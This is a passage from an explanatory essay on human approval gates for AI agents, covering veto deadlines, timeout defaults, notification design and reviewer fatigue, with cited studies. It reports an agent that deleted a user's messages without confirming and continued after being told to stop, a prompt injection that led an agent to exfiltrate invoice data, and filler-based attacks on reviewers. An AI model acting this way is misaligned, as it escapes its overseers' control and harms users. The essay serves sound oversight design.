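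When escalation is due, the runtime sends the request to the approvers one level up, such as those of the parent team, without changing the deadline. An approver can also delegate a request to a colleague whose clearance is high enough for that action, and the runtime logs each transfer.

The schedule counts backwards from the deadline, so a lost message can go unnoticed for hours. Under `dev_review`, the shop's request from 01:12 would not reach a second person until 21:12, twenty hours later. Escalation meant to catch delivery failures should count forwards from the request, with, for example, a reminder after 15 minutes and a second approver after 30.

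A second approver also needs enough information to decide. The engineer's colleague may never have heard of the migration, and someone woken at 01:42 may approve just to get back to sleep. AWS recommends storing the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, its data sources and its possible consequences before sending the notification, and letting the reviewer read them in the approval interface. The approval log should include the times of both the notification and the response, so that the shop can tell whether the message arrived late or the approver took a long time to respond.

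Two AWS documents give much the same advice about unavailable reviewers. A timeout on the waiting step should send the request to secondary reviewers or management, or trigger a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation". AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds that teams should monitor how many approvals are waiting, so that they notice a growing backlog. AWS's tutorial has a one-hour time limit and no escalation, so the shop's request would have expired at 02:12 without reaching a second person.

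### How much to spend on reaching someone

Both positions block the deletion until an approval is on record. Longshore calls denying the action when no one has decided the one non-negotiable step, and a defender of the permission rule would agree. The two positions differ on how much effort to put into making a decision possible.

The harm done by a lost approval message depends on how urgent the action is and what happens when the request times out. Holding the shop's deletion until morning uses some disk space. Redirecting traffic during an outage, an example from Elastic, may need a decision within minutes, and a gate that holds that action because a message went missing prolongs the outage. Connic fails the whole run by default when an approval times out, so one message lost at 01:12 could also prevent all the work that was to follow in the shop's run. With its other setting, the agent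 receives the rejection as the tool's result and can carry on with something else.

An outbox can run on an ordinary database, without a separate messaging system. OpenDataDiscovery's *ADR-0020* (2026), from a data-catalogue project that doesn't involve agents, describes one that queues Slack messages in Postgres and uses a lock to ensure that only one worker sends at a time. Particular Software, which sells a tested outbox, calls building one "very risky and error-prone" and warns that small mistakes can lose messages. Whether built or bought, an outbox ensures only that the runtime keeps trying to send. *Inbox & Outbox patterns for reliable event processing* (2026) says such patterns make failures safe but do not prevent them.

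Requiring acknowledgement is more of a burden than using an outbox because it takes people's attention. When the engineer taps "seen", she confirms that the message arrived, and the runtime can stop repeating it. She still hasn't decided anything, so escalation has to resume if no decision follows. If the phone keeps ringing until she taps, it can wake her for a deletion that could have waited until eight. An outbox seems worthwhile for every approval request, but demanding an acknowledgement makes sense only where delay does damage.

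### Starting work when no approver can be reached

Longshore's system refuses to post an approval prompt if its live receiver is switched off, because a prompt implies that someone is collecting the answer. The check reads a configuration setting, so it can't detect a Slack outage or an engineer who is asleep. A stronger version would refuse to begin gated work unless an approver could be reached. Hermiq's *Approvals*, from a small project, describes a related gate that lets an operator mark a schedule as requiring approval, so that the run doesn't start until someone approves it.

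The argument for refusing to start is that some work does harm if it is left half done. Suppose the shop's agent had to take the website offline, copy the database and then ask for approval to switch to the new one. If nobody answered, the gate would correctly block the switch, but the shop would stay offline all night. If the agent had known at 22:00 that no approver was available, it would have had a good reason to leave the website up.

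The main objection is that such a rule turns a messaging outage into an outage of the agent. Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025) reports that on 26 September 2025, from about 14:00 to 17:15 Pacific time, custom apps received false rate-limit errors when they tried to read conversations. A start check that read a thread to test Slack would have kept every run under the rule from starting for more than three hours. Yet the calls Slack names are for reading conversations, so prompts and clicks may have worked throughout. Conversely, the same check would have passed on a normal evening even if the engineer's phone was switched off. The rule could also create a deadlock, since an agent meant to restart a company's own chat server couldn't start while that server was down.

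Defenders of the check can reply that it only restricts permission and never grants it:

`may start = permitted(policy, decision record, time) AND approver reachable`

Adding a condition with AND can only make the approval check stricter, so an outage can't cause an unapproved deletion. The reply is therefore correct about permission, but refusal can still do harm, because a run that never starts doesn't make the nightly backup or install a security fix. Applying the condition to work that needs no approval repeats the fault of letting a progress message stall a run.

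*Fail-closed behavior guide*, the documentation of a small gateway project, separates failures that block one call from failures that keep the whole gateway from starting. A database error during a permission check blocks only that call. A policy file that the gateway can't parse keeps it from starting, because no call can be checked without the file. A missing approver is more like the database error, because her absence affects only the actions that need her approval.

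OpenClaw applies its check at this level. When a command needs a prompt and no interface is reachable, the `askFallback` setting determines the result. The default is to deny the command. The operator can instead let the command run if it is on an approved list, or let any command run, in which case commands can run without approval during an outage. If a command is denied at once rather than held, the agent learns that it did not run and can move on, but the engineer finds nothing to approve at eight unless the agent asks again.

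For the original migration, the shop should let the run begin, because the copy is useful by itself and the deletion can wait. For the version that takes the website offline, the runtime should ask the engineer beforehand to confirm that she will be available until 02:00, and the policy should require her stored answer. The strict permission rule allows this check because the stored answer is a decision record. A successful send would not satisfy the policy. The engineer might still fall asleep at 01:00, so the plan also needs a way to restore the old website without anyone's approval.

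## Acting unless someone objects before a deadline

If nobody answers an approval request, the gated work stops, even if the runtime repeatedly tries to reach someone. With a veto deadline, the work goes ahead unless someone objects in time. For example, the agent schedules the shop's customer email at 02:30, and it goes out at 07:00 if nobody has objected by then.

### From proposal to action

1. The runtime records the proposal, with the exact text, the recipients and the deadline. The engineer's silence can only cover the text in front of her, so if the agent rewrites the email at 04:00, the runtime should withdraw the proposal and start a new one with a new deadline.
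2. The clock starts. In the simplest design this happens at 02:30, as soon as the runtime has stored the proposal, even if no message has left the machine. The shop's policy should set a minimum period, because an agent that may choose its own deadline could choose two minutes.
3. The worker sends a notice. It should describe the action, give the deadline and state that the email will go out if nobody objects.
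4. The runtime accepts an objection from anyone entitled to make one, and stores it as a veto.
5. At 07:00 the runtime looks for a veto. If it finds none, it changes the status from "scheduled" to "sending" in a single database step and sends the email. A veto that arrives before that step stops the email, and anyone who objects later should get a reply that it was too late.

The shop's runtime crashes at 05:15, between the notice and the deadline. If the engineer wakes at six and taps Object, no process is running to store her veto. After a restart at 07:30, a runtime that only compares the clock with the deadline would send the email at once. The runtime should instead extend the deadline by the length of the outage. It should also hold the email until the deadline rather than schedule it with an outside mail service, where a veto can't stop it.

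Some software doesn't run a timer. According to the *Timeout* page in the documentation for Agno, a framework for building agents, Agno checks the deadline only when the developer's program calls it to continue the run. If the deadline is 07:00 and the program next makes that call at 09:00, the email goes out at 09:00. Agno then resolves the request according to its timeout setting, so developers should test whether a refusal entered at 08:30 still counts.

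### The case for counting silence as consent

*Escalation and Governance*, an essay on an engineer's website, describes a hypothetical coding agent that finishes a task in 15 minutes and then waits four hours for a review. For reversible, medium-risk work, the essay recommends that the agent tell the reviewer it will merge its change in 15 minutes unless the reviewer vetoes it. The agent works on something else in the meantime. The gain is larger overnight, because the agent can finish a series of changes that build on one another by morning instead of stopping at the first to wait for approval.

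A veto deadline also saves attention, though less than it seems to. Suppose an agent proposes forty small changes a day and one of them is wrong. The reviewer would record forty decisions with an approval gate but only one with a veto deadline. She still has to read all forty changes to find the wrong one, so the only certain saving is not having to record the thirty-nine approvals.

Institutions outside AI use the same method. In a diplomatic silence procedure, a chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and the text passes if no delegation objects. *Optimistic Governance* describes a version used by the Optimism Collective, which governs a blockchain network. The collective's Foundation proposes actions that take effect after a review period unless the Token House, one of the collective's two governing houses, vetoes them. Modules for Safe, software for jointly controlled crypto accounts,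 can also carry out the result of a vote unless a designated party objects. These arrangements rely on someone watching for proposals. The shop's only engineer is asleep, so she can't do this as a delegation's staff can.

### Settings in current products

In several products, one setting determines whether an action goes ahead when nobody replies. Veto's *human in the loop* describes software that checks an agent's tool calls against rules and refers some of them to a person. By default, the referred calls need approval to run. If no reply comes in time, Veto denies the call when `timeoutBehavior` is set to "block" and runs it when the setting is "allow". Veto labels "allow" as risky and recommends it only for non-critical operations or where availability matters more than strict approval. SafeAI's *approval workflows* describes a similar choice, with denial as the default.

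HiveMQ, whose platform runs agents on industrial data, has the opposite default. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent does not ask for approval. If the operator turns approvals on and sets nothing more specific, the agent waits five minutes for an answer, then executes the action as if a person had approved it.

| Product | Time limit | Default if nobody answers | Other settings |
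|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 30 seconds in the sample configuration | Deny the call | Allow it |
| SafeAI | 1 hour | Deny the request | Allow it |
| Agno | None | Keep waiting | After a set time, approve, skip the step or cancel the workflow |
| HiveMQ | 5 minutes | Run the action | Skip or reject it |

HiveMQ also has a "controlled" lane, where it says actions run only after explicit approval. But the order of settings on the same page falls back to "continue" for controlled actions too. Operators should therefore follow HiveMQ's advice to set "reject" explicitly rather than rely on the lane's name.

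Operators understand a timeout set to "allow" differently from a veto deadline, even if the code is identical. An engineer who gets a veto notice knows that the email will go out unless she objects, but if she gets an approval request, she may assume the action is waiting for her and put it aside if she is unsure. Veto's sample rule covers bank transfers above $10,000, and if its timeout were set to "allow", she would have 30 seconds before the money moved. The same timeout applies when the approval server is down, so an outage would let through every call that needs approval. Fitkin, in *AI Approval Workflows*, rejects such settings outright and holds that a gate needs an explicit, recorded human decision.

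The word "veto" doesn't reliably indicate the behaviour either. In *I Added a Human Veto to My PM Agent*, Kondratiuk describes an approval gate: his agent posts a project summary to a team channel only after he approves the draft, and if he doesn't react, the workflow alerts him and ends the task. He later cut the waiting time from two hours to 30 minutes, with increasingly insistent pings. Under a veto deadline, the same cut would have left him a quarter of the time to object.

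### Questions that answered themselves

Claude Code can ask its user multiple-choice questions in the middle of a task. In the blog post *make claude code wait for your answer again*, a user complains that Claude Code had started choosing an answer itself after 60 seconds. Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, explained in an online discussion that questions had been unexpectedly holding up long jobs. Another user there agreed that this was a real problem. They had left a job that should have run for hours and returned to find an unanswered question from early in the run.

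Thariq apologised and said the change should have been optional and listed in the changelog. He had not designed the question tool as a safety gate, but some users had come to treat it as one. According to Anthropic's release notes, questions no longer continue automatically by default, but users can opt in to an idle timeout. In *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, Tsukuboshi (2026) recommends the timeout to people who step away from a running task.

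Codex has a comparable timer. In *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a guide from the software vendor Aident, Mercer (2026) traces it to an optional field on the question tool and supplies a hook that removes the field. Mercer would still let an agent take the narrowest option in read-only research when the user is away, but would never treat silence as approval for a deletion, a purchase or an external message. Jules, Google's coding agent, writes a plan before any code and eventually approves the plan itself if the user navigates away, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Less is at stake at that point, because a bad plan mostly wastes work, provided that someone reviews the code before it goes live.

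Counting silence as refusal can also do harm. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports telling the agent to plan first, then switching to another task. Cursor's request to enter planning mode expired after 15 seconds, and the agent treated the timeout as a rejection and skipped the planning. In HiveMQ's more serious example of a controlled action, an agent asks to stop a production line after a failed quality check. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent cancels the stop and the line keeps running. The default should risk the mistake that is easier to repair, which for a production line may well be an unnecessary stop.

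Whatever the default, the runtime should record a missing answer differently from a user's decision. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, describes questions that closed without any user action after 44 seconds to three hours. The agent received the same text as when a user deliberately skips a question, and took it as consent to continue. A separate status such as "expired, no answer" would have let the agent stop before doing anything destructive.

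### What a lost notice does under each rule

At 07:00 the runtime finds no veto on record whether the engineer read the notice and had no objection, slept through it or never received it. Delivery isn't part of the rule, but it affects the outcome because the notice is her only prompt to object unless she happens to open the inbox.

To see how much this matters, let r be the chance that the notice arrives in time, s the chance that the engineer then reads it in time, and v the chance that she then recognises a bad action and stops it. Assume that she never stops a good one.

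Under a veto deadline, she stops a bad action only if all three things happen, so it proceeds with probability 1 − rsv. Under an approval gate, a bad action proceeds only if she receives the request, reads it and wrongly approves it, which has probability rs(1 − v). But the gate also holds a good action whenever she doesn't read the request in time, which has probability 1 − rs.

The values below are illustrative, not measurements.

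| Situation | r | s | v | Bad action proceeds: veto deadline | Bad action proceeds: gate | Good action held: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 45% | 14% | 31% |
| No delivery | 0 | any | any | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Perfect delivery | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 44% | 14% | 30% |
| Engineer probably asleep | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 92% | 2% | 90% |
| Engineer at her desk | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 26% | 19% | 7% |

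An outbox can bring r close to 1, but with the starting values, even perfect delivery lowers the risk under the veto deadline by only about one percentage point. The larger weakness is s, the chance that anyone reads the notice before the deadline.

The two rules differ only when the engineer doesn't answer. Subtracting one risk from the other gives (1 − rsv) − rs(1 − v) = 1 − rs, which is also the share of good actions that the gate holds. To choose between the rules, let p be the share of proposals that are bad, L the loss when a bad action proceeds and D the cost of delaying a good one. The veto deadline is cheaper on average when

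`p × L < (1 − p) × D`

Neither r nor s appears in this condition, so better delivery narrows the gap between the rules but doesn't change which one does less harm on average. If one proposal in a hundred is bad, the veto deadline does less harm only while a bad action is less than 99 times as harmful as a delay. A faulty code change that takes an hour to undo could be under that limit. A wrong email to every customer is probably over it, because sending the correct email a few hours late does the shop almost no harm. Fitkin makes a similar comparison in words and also counts the reviewer's time, which would favour the veto deadline if the reviewer can skip some of the reading.

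The model leaves out the engineer's ability to approve held actions at eight, so those actions are usually delayed rather than lost. She can also wrongly approve bad ones then, so the gate's 14% would rise towards 20% as she works through the backlog. The model also leaves out clustered failures. If the push service is down all night, every veto deadline that night passes without a chance to object, whereas a gate would hold all of those actions. The model also assumes bad proposals are accidental, but an attacker who controls an agent could deliberately submit them at 02:30, when s is lowest.

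### Limiting the damage and raising the chance of an objection

Restricting veto deadlines to reversible actions reduces the loss L but leaves the 45% unchanged. It also requires agreement on what "reversible" means. *Escalation and Governance* treats merging code as suitable for a veto deadline, while Fitkin lists merges to protected branches among irreversible actions. They may be describing different systems. If a merge only changes a shared copy of the code, a programmer can revert it, but if it automatically updates the shop's website, customers may pay wrong prices before anyone reverts it. HiveMQ's test distinguishes these cases by how long it takes to restore the previous state and whether anything outside the platform acts on the result first.

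By that test, the shop chose the wrong rule for its email. HiveMQ calls a customer email effectively irreversible and requires approval for it. Fitkin does the same for bulk customer emails, and *Escalation and Governance* does the same for contact with large numbers of external users. AWS asks for stricter approval of external communications generally.

A reversible action also stays in effect until someone notices it. Fitkin describes a pricing agent that gave a customer a 40% discount. The finance department discovered it eleven days later, when undoing it meant renegotiating the contract. The runtime should therefore report each action it takes after a deadline passes without objection, and include a way to undo it.

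Counting only staffed hours toward the deadline raises s. If the shop counts from 09:00 to 17:00, a proposal made at 02:30 with a four-and-a-half-hour deadline comes due at 13:30. The runtime needs only a calendar for this, so permission still depends on policy, records and time. However, the shop gives up the overnight progress that made the veto deadline attractive, and the calendar is wrong when the engineer is ill. HiveMQ suggests sending requests to someone on call or running the agent only in staffed hours. It also offers a short timeout followed by "continue" for unstaffed periods, but only for actions that can tolerate running without approval.

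Reminders help less than they would if the engineer's chances of reading each message were independent. In that case, a second message with a 69% chance of being read would cut the risk under the veto deadline from 45% to 28%. But the reminder goes to the same phone, and an engineer who slept through the first message may sleep through the second. A reminder must also leave enough time to respond. Cursor can alert users who are in another window, but the alert doesn't extend the 15-second limit.

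### Making permission wait for an acknowledgement

The runtime can also require the engineer to acknowledge the notice with a tap. The shop could use this in two ways:

```
Clock starts at acknowledgement
    permitted = acknowledged
                AND now >= acknowledgement time + 2 hours
                AND no veto

Approval required without acknowledgement
    permitted = approved
                OR (acknowledged by 06:00 AND now >= 07:00 AND no veto)
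```

With the first formula, a tap at 06:30 moves the deadline to 08:30, and without a tap the email never goes out. With the second, the deadline stays at 07:00 if she has tapped by 06:00. Otherwise, the email waits for her recorded approval.

Both formulas make permission depend on delivery, which the permission rule forbids as written. They still serve the rule's purpose, which was to keep an outage from authorising anything. Under a plain veto deadline, an outage can let through an email that the engineer would have stopped, whereas here it can only hold the email back. The acknowledgement requirement is best understood as refining the rule so that failed delivery can withhold permission but never create it.

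The acknowledgement has to come from a person. If the runtime accepts an automatic receipt from the phone, a bad action proceeds with probability r(1 − sv). With the starting values that is 43%, barely below the original 45%, because a phone can confirm delivery while its owner sleeps. If only the engineer's own tap counts, and she taps whenever she reads the notice, a bad action proceeds with probability rs(1 − v), or 14%, and a good one waits with probability 1 − rs, or 31%, the same as with the approval gate.

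A shop that requires a personal acknowledgement therefore loses nearly all the speed it hoped to gain from the veto deadline. The one remaining convenience is that the engineer can acknowledge a list of ten proposals with one tap and then object to any of them before the deadline. This gives the shop less control than an approval gate would, because an engineer who taps "seen" while half asleep can let the email go out at seven.

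*Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes a test version of Codex in which a new question shows a countdown that disappears once the user opens the question or starts typing. This gives a user who is already reading as long as she needs, but it doesn't protect a user who is away, whereas a clock that starts at acknowledgement does.

Either formula also changes the test that compares a working sender with a failing one. Fewer actions should now run when sending fails, so the tester has to check that no action runs only because its notice was lost.

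## Which events should interrupt a person, and how often

A veto deadline protects the shop only if the engineer reads the notice, and she will probably read it less carefully if her phone has already buzzed thirty times that night. So the runtime needs a rule for which events to send at once and which to leave until morning. A reasonable rule is to interrupt a person only when she can act on the event and waiting would be clearly worse.

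| Event | Who can act | By when | Cost of missing it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval request | An operator with authority over that action | Before the delay does damage | The action waits, along with any work that depends on it | Immediate push if the damage would start before she next checks; otherwise a quiet inbox entry |
| Approaching veto deadline | Anyone entitled to object | Early enough to read the proposal and stop it | The action goes ahead unexamined | Immediate push |
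| Incident | Whoever can stop the run or cut off its access | Within minutes if harm may be continuing | The harm spreads | Immediate push to the person on call |
| Run failure | Whoever can repair or restart the run | In time to finish before someone needs the result | Lost hours, or a late result | Immediate push if the restart can't wait; otherwise an inbox entry |
| Completed run | Whoever will check or use the result | When they next need it | The result sits unused | Inbox entry; push only if someone asked for one |
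| Progress | Usually nobody | No deadline | Almost nothing | Digest |

By this rule, the deletion request at 01:12 goes to the inbox, because the table can wait until eight. The blocked connection at 03:40 warrants a push notification, because the script is still on the machine and may try another address. The crash at 05:15 may also warrant one, depending on when the shop needs the new database. The notice about the 07:00 email is useful only if it wakes the engineer. If it isn't worth waking the engineer for, the shop should set a later deadline.

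Existing tools usually set a notification's urgency by event type. agentbell, a command-line tool that sends agents' messages to a phone, marks failures as urgent, requests for permission or input as high, finished turns as normal and started turns as low. A fixed scale is easy to configure, but it gives a failed overnight experiment the same urgency as a failed backup. Optimizely, whose Opal platform runs agents for businesses, also routes notifications by person. Users are notified about the runs they started, and anyone who created or watches an agent gets a warning when one of its runs falls outside that agent's learned baseline.

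### What a usable message contains

Anthropic's sample script for desktop alerts displays the text "Claude Code needs your attention". That is enough for someone who can switch to the terminal and look. An engineer in bed can't tell from it whether to get up. For the deletion, she needs the exact action, its target, the consequence and the deadline:

```
Approval needed (request 41)
Action:       drop table customers_old
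Target:       live shop database
Consequence:  permanently deletes 84,210 customer records;
              last backup at 21:30
Deadline:     none; the table stays until you decide
```

She can also see from the last line what happens if she does nothing. In a veto notice, that line would read "sends at 07:00 unless you object". The number lets her answer the right request when two are open.

Operators can't always tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and filesystems, attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that gave the user too little information. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it permits whatever the script contains.

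*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them malicious, using one of four prompts.

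| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The effect of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the adjusted 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Stating the consequence didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with each of the last two prompts. Operators would probably do worse in practice, because few work where half the requests are attacks.

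The consequence stated in an approval request should come from the runtime's records, not from the agent's description of its own work. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files the agent used to make others. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. It missed the other 13, so an operator relying on it would have received approval requests that left out the reason to refuse.

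Fuller messages also take longer to read. At the median speeds in the experiment, a hundred requests a day would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the stated consequence. A team that wants people to read the fuller messages therefore has to send fewer of them.

### When to send it

Some messages become unnecessary within seconds. Claude Code's six-second delay on permission prompts filters out many of these. It also waits about 60 seconds after finishing a response before it reports that it is idle, according to Anthropic. Someone at the keyboard has usually answered or typed something by then. A six-second delay makes little difference to an engineer who is asleep, but it matters more when the time limit is short. It would use up 40% of the 15 seconds that Cursor allowed for a request to enter planning mode.

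agentbell uses the length of the work instead. With five of the agents it supports, including Claude Code and Codex, it sends nothing when a turn finishes in under a minute, since whoever started the turn is probably still there. Failures always produce a push, and so do turns whose length it doesn't know. The rule depends on what the runtime reports. Gemini CLI supplies neither a duration nor a failure event, so its users get a "finished" push after every turn and no separate alert when one fails.

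A minimum task length works poorly at night, because a two-hour task that ends at 03:00 passes it but still isn't worth waking anyone for. Quiet hours are meant for this, but their defaults need checking. agentbell's quiet hours hold back only low-priority messages unless the user raises the threshold, so a run that finishes at 03:00 still rings. Users can choose whether agentbell drops held messages or delivers them with the next push after the quiet period, rather than as soon as that period ends. Four or more held messages arrive as one summary. agentbell never holds approval questions, so to keep the deletion request silent until eight, the shop would have to route it to the inbox before it reached agentbell.

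Repeated events also need a rule. agentbell sends an identical message only once within five seconds. That prevents a duplicate notification when an event fires twice in quick succession, but not a stream of them when a script tries a blocked address every minute until morning. The runtime could send one push for the first attempt, count the rest in the inbox entry and push again only if the script tries a new address.

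Events that the runtime decides not to push should still appear in the inbox. agentbell records each skipped message with the reason, so the engineer can see later why her phone stayed silent. In Claude Code, unattended work can finish or fail without a notification, because it sends notifications about background sessions only while the agent view, a screen that lists those sessions, is open.

### Events the model chooses to report

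A notification can come from the runtime when something changes, such as a call reaching a gate, or from the model, which calls a messaging tool when it judges that the operator should know.

agentbell supports both. For six agents it installs hooks that the surrounding program runs, and the model has no say in them. For six others, including Cursor and Aider, it writes an instruction into a rules file that asks the agent to report when it finishes, fails or needs input. agentbell's documentation warns that this works only as well as the model follows the rule.

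Approval requests should not depend on the model choosing to send them, because they are often needed to catch mistakes that the model fails to detect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or file telling the model not to ask for approval.

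Failure alerts can't depend on the model either, because after a crash or a rate limit no model is running to send them.

Model-raised messages are still useful for things no runtime rule would detect. While copying the shop's records, the agent might notice that a third of the customers have no email address, which would change the engineer's plans for the announcement. Such a message can go to the inbox, labeled as written by the model. The runtime should limit how many push notifications a model may send, since too many could cause the engineer to miss an important alert.

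### How people respond to many requests

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 prompts if 97 were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but people also reject plans over matters of taste that don't come up with a single command.

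Users' settings are stronger evidence that frequent prompts wear people down. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports. Tired operators may skim the prompts for a while, but they can also switch them off and review nothing.

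People also approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. According to Anthropic usage data reported by The Decoder, new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That may be a sensible way to supervise a run from a desk, but a person who is asleep can't intervene.

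The most direct test is an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. They worked in a prepared coding environment and knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know what the evaluators were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

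The experiment has several limitations. The testers weren't protecting their own work, so they had less to lose than the shop's engineer and knew less about what was normal. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and if long sessions attracted less careful testers, fatigue accounts for only part of the fall in the catch rate. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative it was testing. Even so, the catch rate was only 17% among testers who had seen few prompts, which suggests that fatigue isn't the whole problem and that many people never examine permission prompts closely.

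A smaller experiment found no benefit from fewer prompts. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions itself and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

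| Group | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when shown | Average time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

The first two groups are the better test of prompt volume, because everyone in them saw all seven unrequested actions. The second group saw barely half as many prompts and still approved slightly more of them. Its members may have assumed that the model had already filtered out anything serious. The result for the standing rules is harder to interpret. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Those who chose "never" didn't see the prompts that their rule blocked, so the people who did answer those prompts were probably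 more permissive. Yan also assigned later recruits only to this group.

The findings of the two experiments can both be true if eighteen decisions in a session of about eleven minutes are too few to tire anyone, but fifty routine prompts are enough to. In that case, cutting prompts from a hundred to twenty should help more than cutting them from eighteen to ten.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are concerned about tiredness within a session, but they also argue that overseeing AI systems gradually erodes the skills that oversight needs. Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, reviews decades of research on automation. It draws on Bainbridge (1983), who observed that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator has for the moment when it fails. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which developers train models on users' approvals,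 and careless approvals teach the next model that bad actions are acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that simply reducing the number of requests can cause its own problem. An engineer who approves two actions a month will be fresh for each, but she may no longer know the system well enough to judge them. They instead recommend adding friction at strategic points, rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and helping them maintain the skills of the job itself.

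The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed disliked the repetition and couldn't see what their interventions changed, which also bothered them. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating. After the researchers redesigned the interface, the tutors still doubted whether their work mattered. A runtime could at least report what happened after a refusal, for example that the agent found the correct customer and carried on.

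### A model of a reviewer with limited attention

A runtime that asks its operator about five hundred actions a day looks safer than one that asks about five, but only if the operator reads the last request as carefully as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) works out what happens if she doesn't.

Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and deliberately included many hard ones. By his labels, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should never run. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold ran at once, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. Her reliability, the probability that she stops a dangerous action, depends on how many requests she has already handled:

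`r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))`

Here n is the position of the request in her queue and C is her capacity. With C = 25, she stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. At the 45th request she stops 60% of them, and from the 65th onwards 20%.

Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the model let them run or because the tired reviewer approved them.

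| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring everything is worse in each row because every request uses up attention. Suppose the runtime adds one request near the start of a long queue, while the reviewer is fresh. If the added action has probability q of being dangerous, she prevents q dangerous actions on average. But the addition also moves every later request back by one place. Reliability falls over a stretch of 40 requests, and each of them becomes two percentage points less reliable. If a share d of those 40 is dangerous, she misses another 40 × 0.02 × d, or 0.8d. The added request therefore improves safety only if

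`q > 0.8 × d`

In Turan's set, 83 of the 125 actions are dangerous by his definition, so d is about 0.66 and asking about an action helps only if it is at least 53% likely to be dangerous. In ordinary work, where perhaps one action in a hundred is dangerous, the threshold would be 0.8%. The model therefore gives a reason to drop requests that are less risky than the ones they compete with, but not a universal number of requests.

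Referring too many actions to a reviewer also helps an attacker hide a malicious one. Turan simulates an attack that places a malicious action behind harmless filler. If the runtime refers 88% of routine actions, 50 filler actions put the malicious one at about 45th in the queue, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25 approves it 40% of the time. If the runtime refers only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 filler actions before the attack begins to work, though enough filler defeats either setting.

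Turan states that this is a simulation, not a study of people. He chose the shape and steepness of the decline, so the conclusion that too many requests make things worse follows from his assumption. He also assigned the labels alone. Three simulated reviewers, all language models with different instructions, agreed only moderately (a score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The formula also leaves out recovery, so the modelled reviewer does not improve even after a night's sleep.

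Anthropic's testers changed in the direction the model predicts, but their starting catch rate of 17% does not match the model's. A reviewer who catches so little when fresh has little attention to preserve, so a better message may help more than a shorter queue. Turan's best settings still refer about two thirds of actions to the reviewer, so his results support leaving out the safest requests but give little support for removing nearly all requests.

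### Automated review of routine actions

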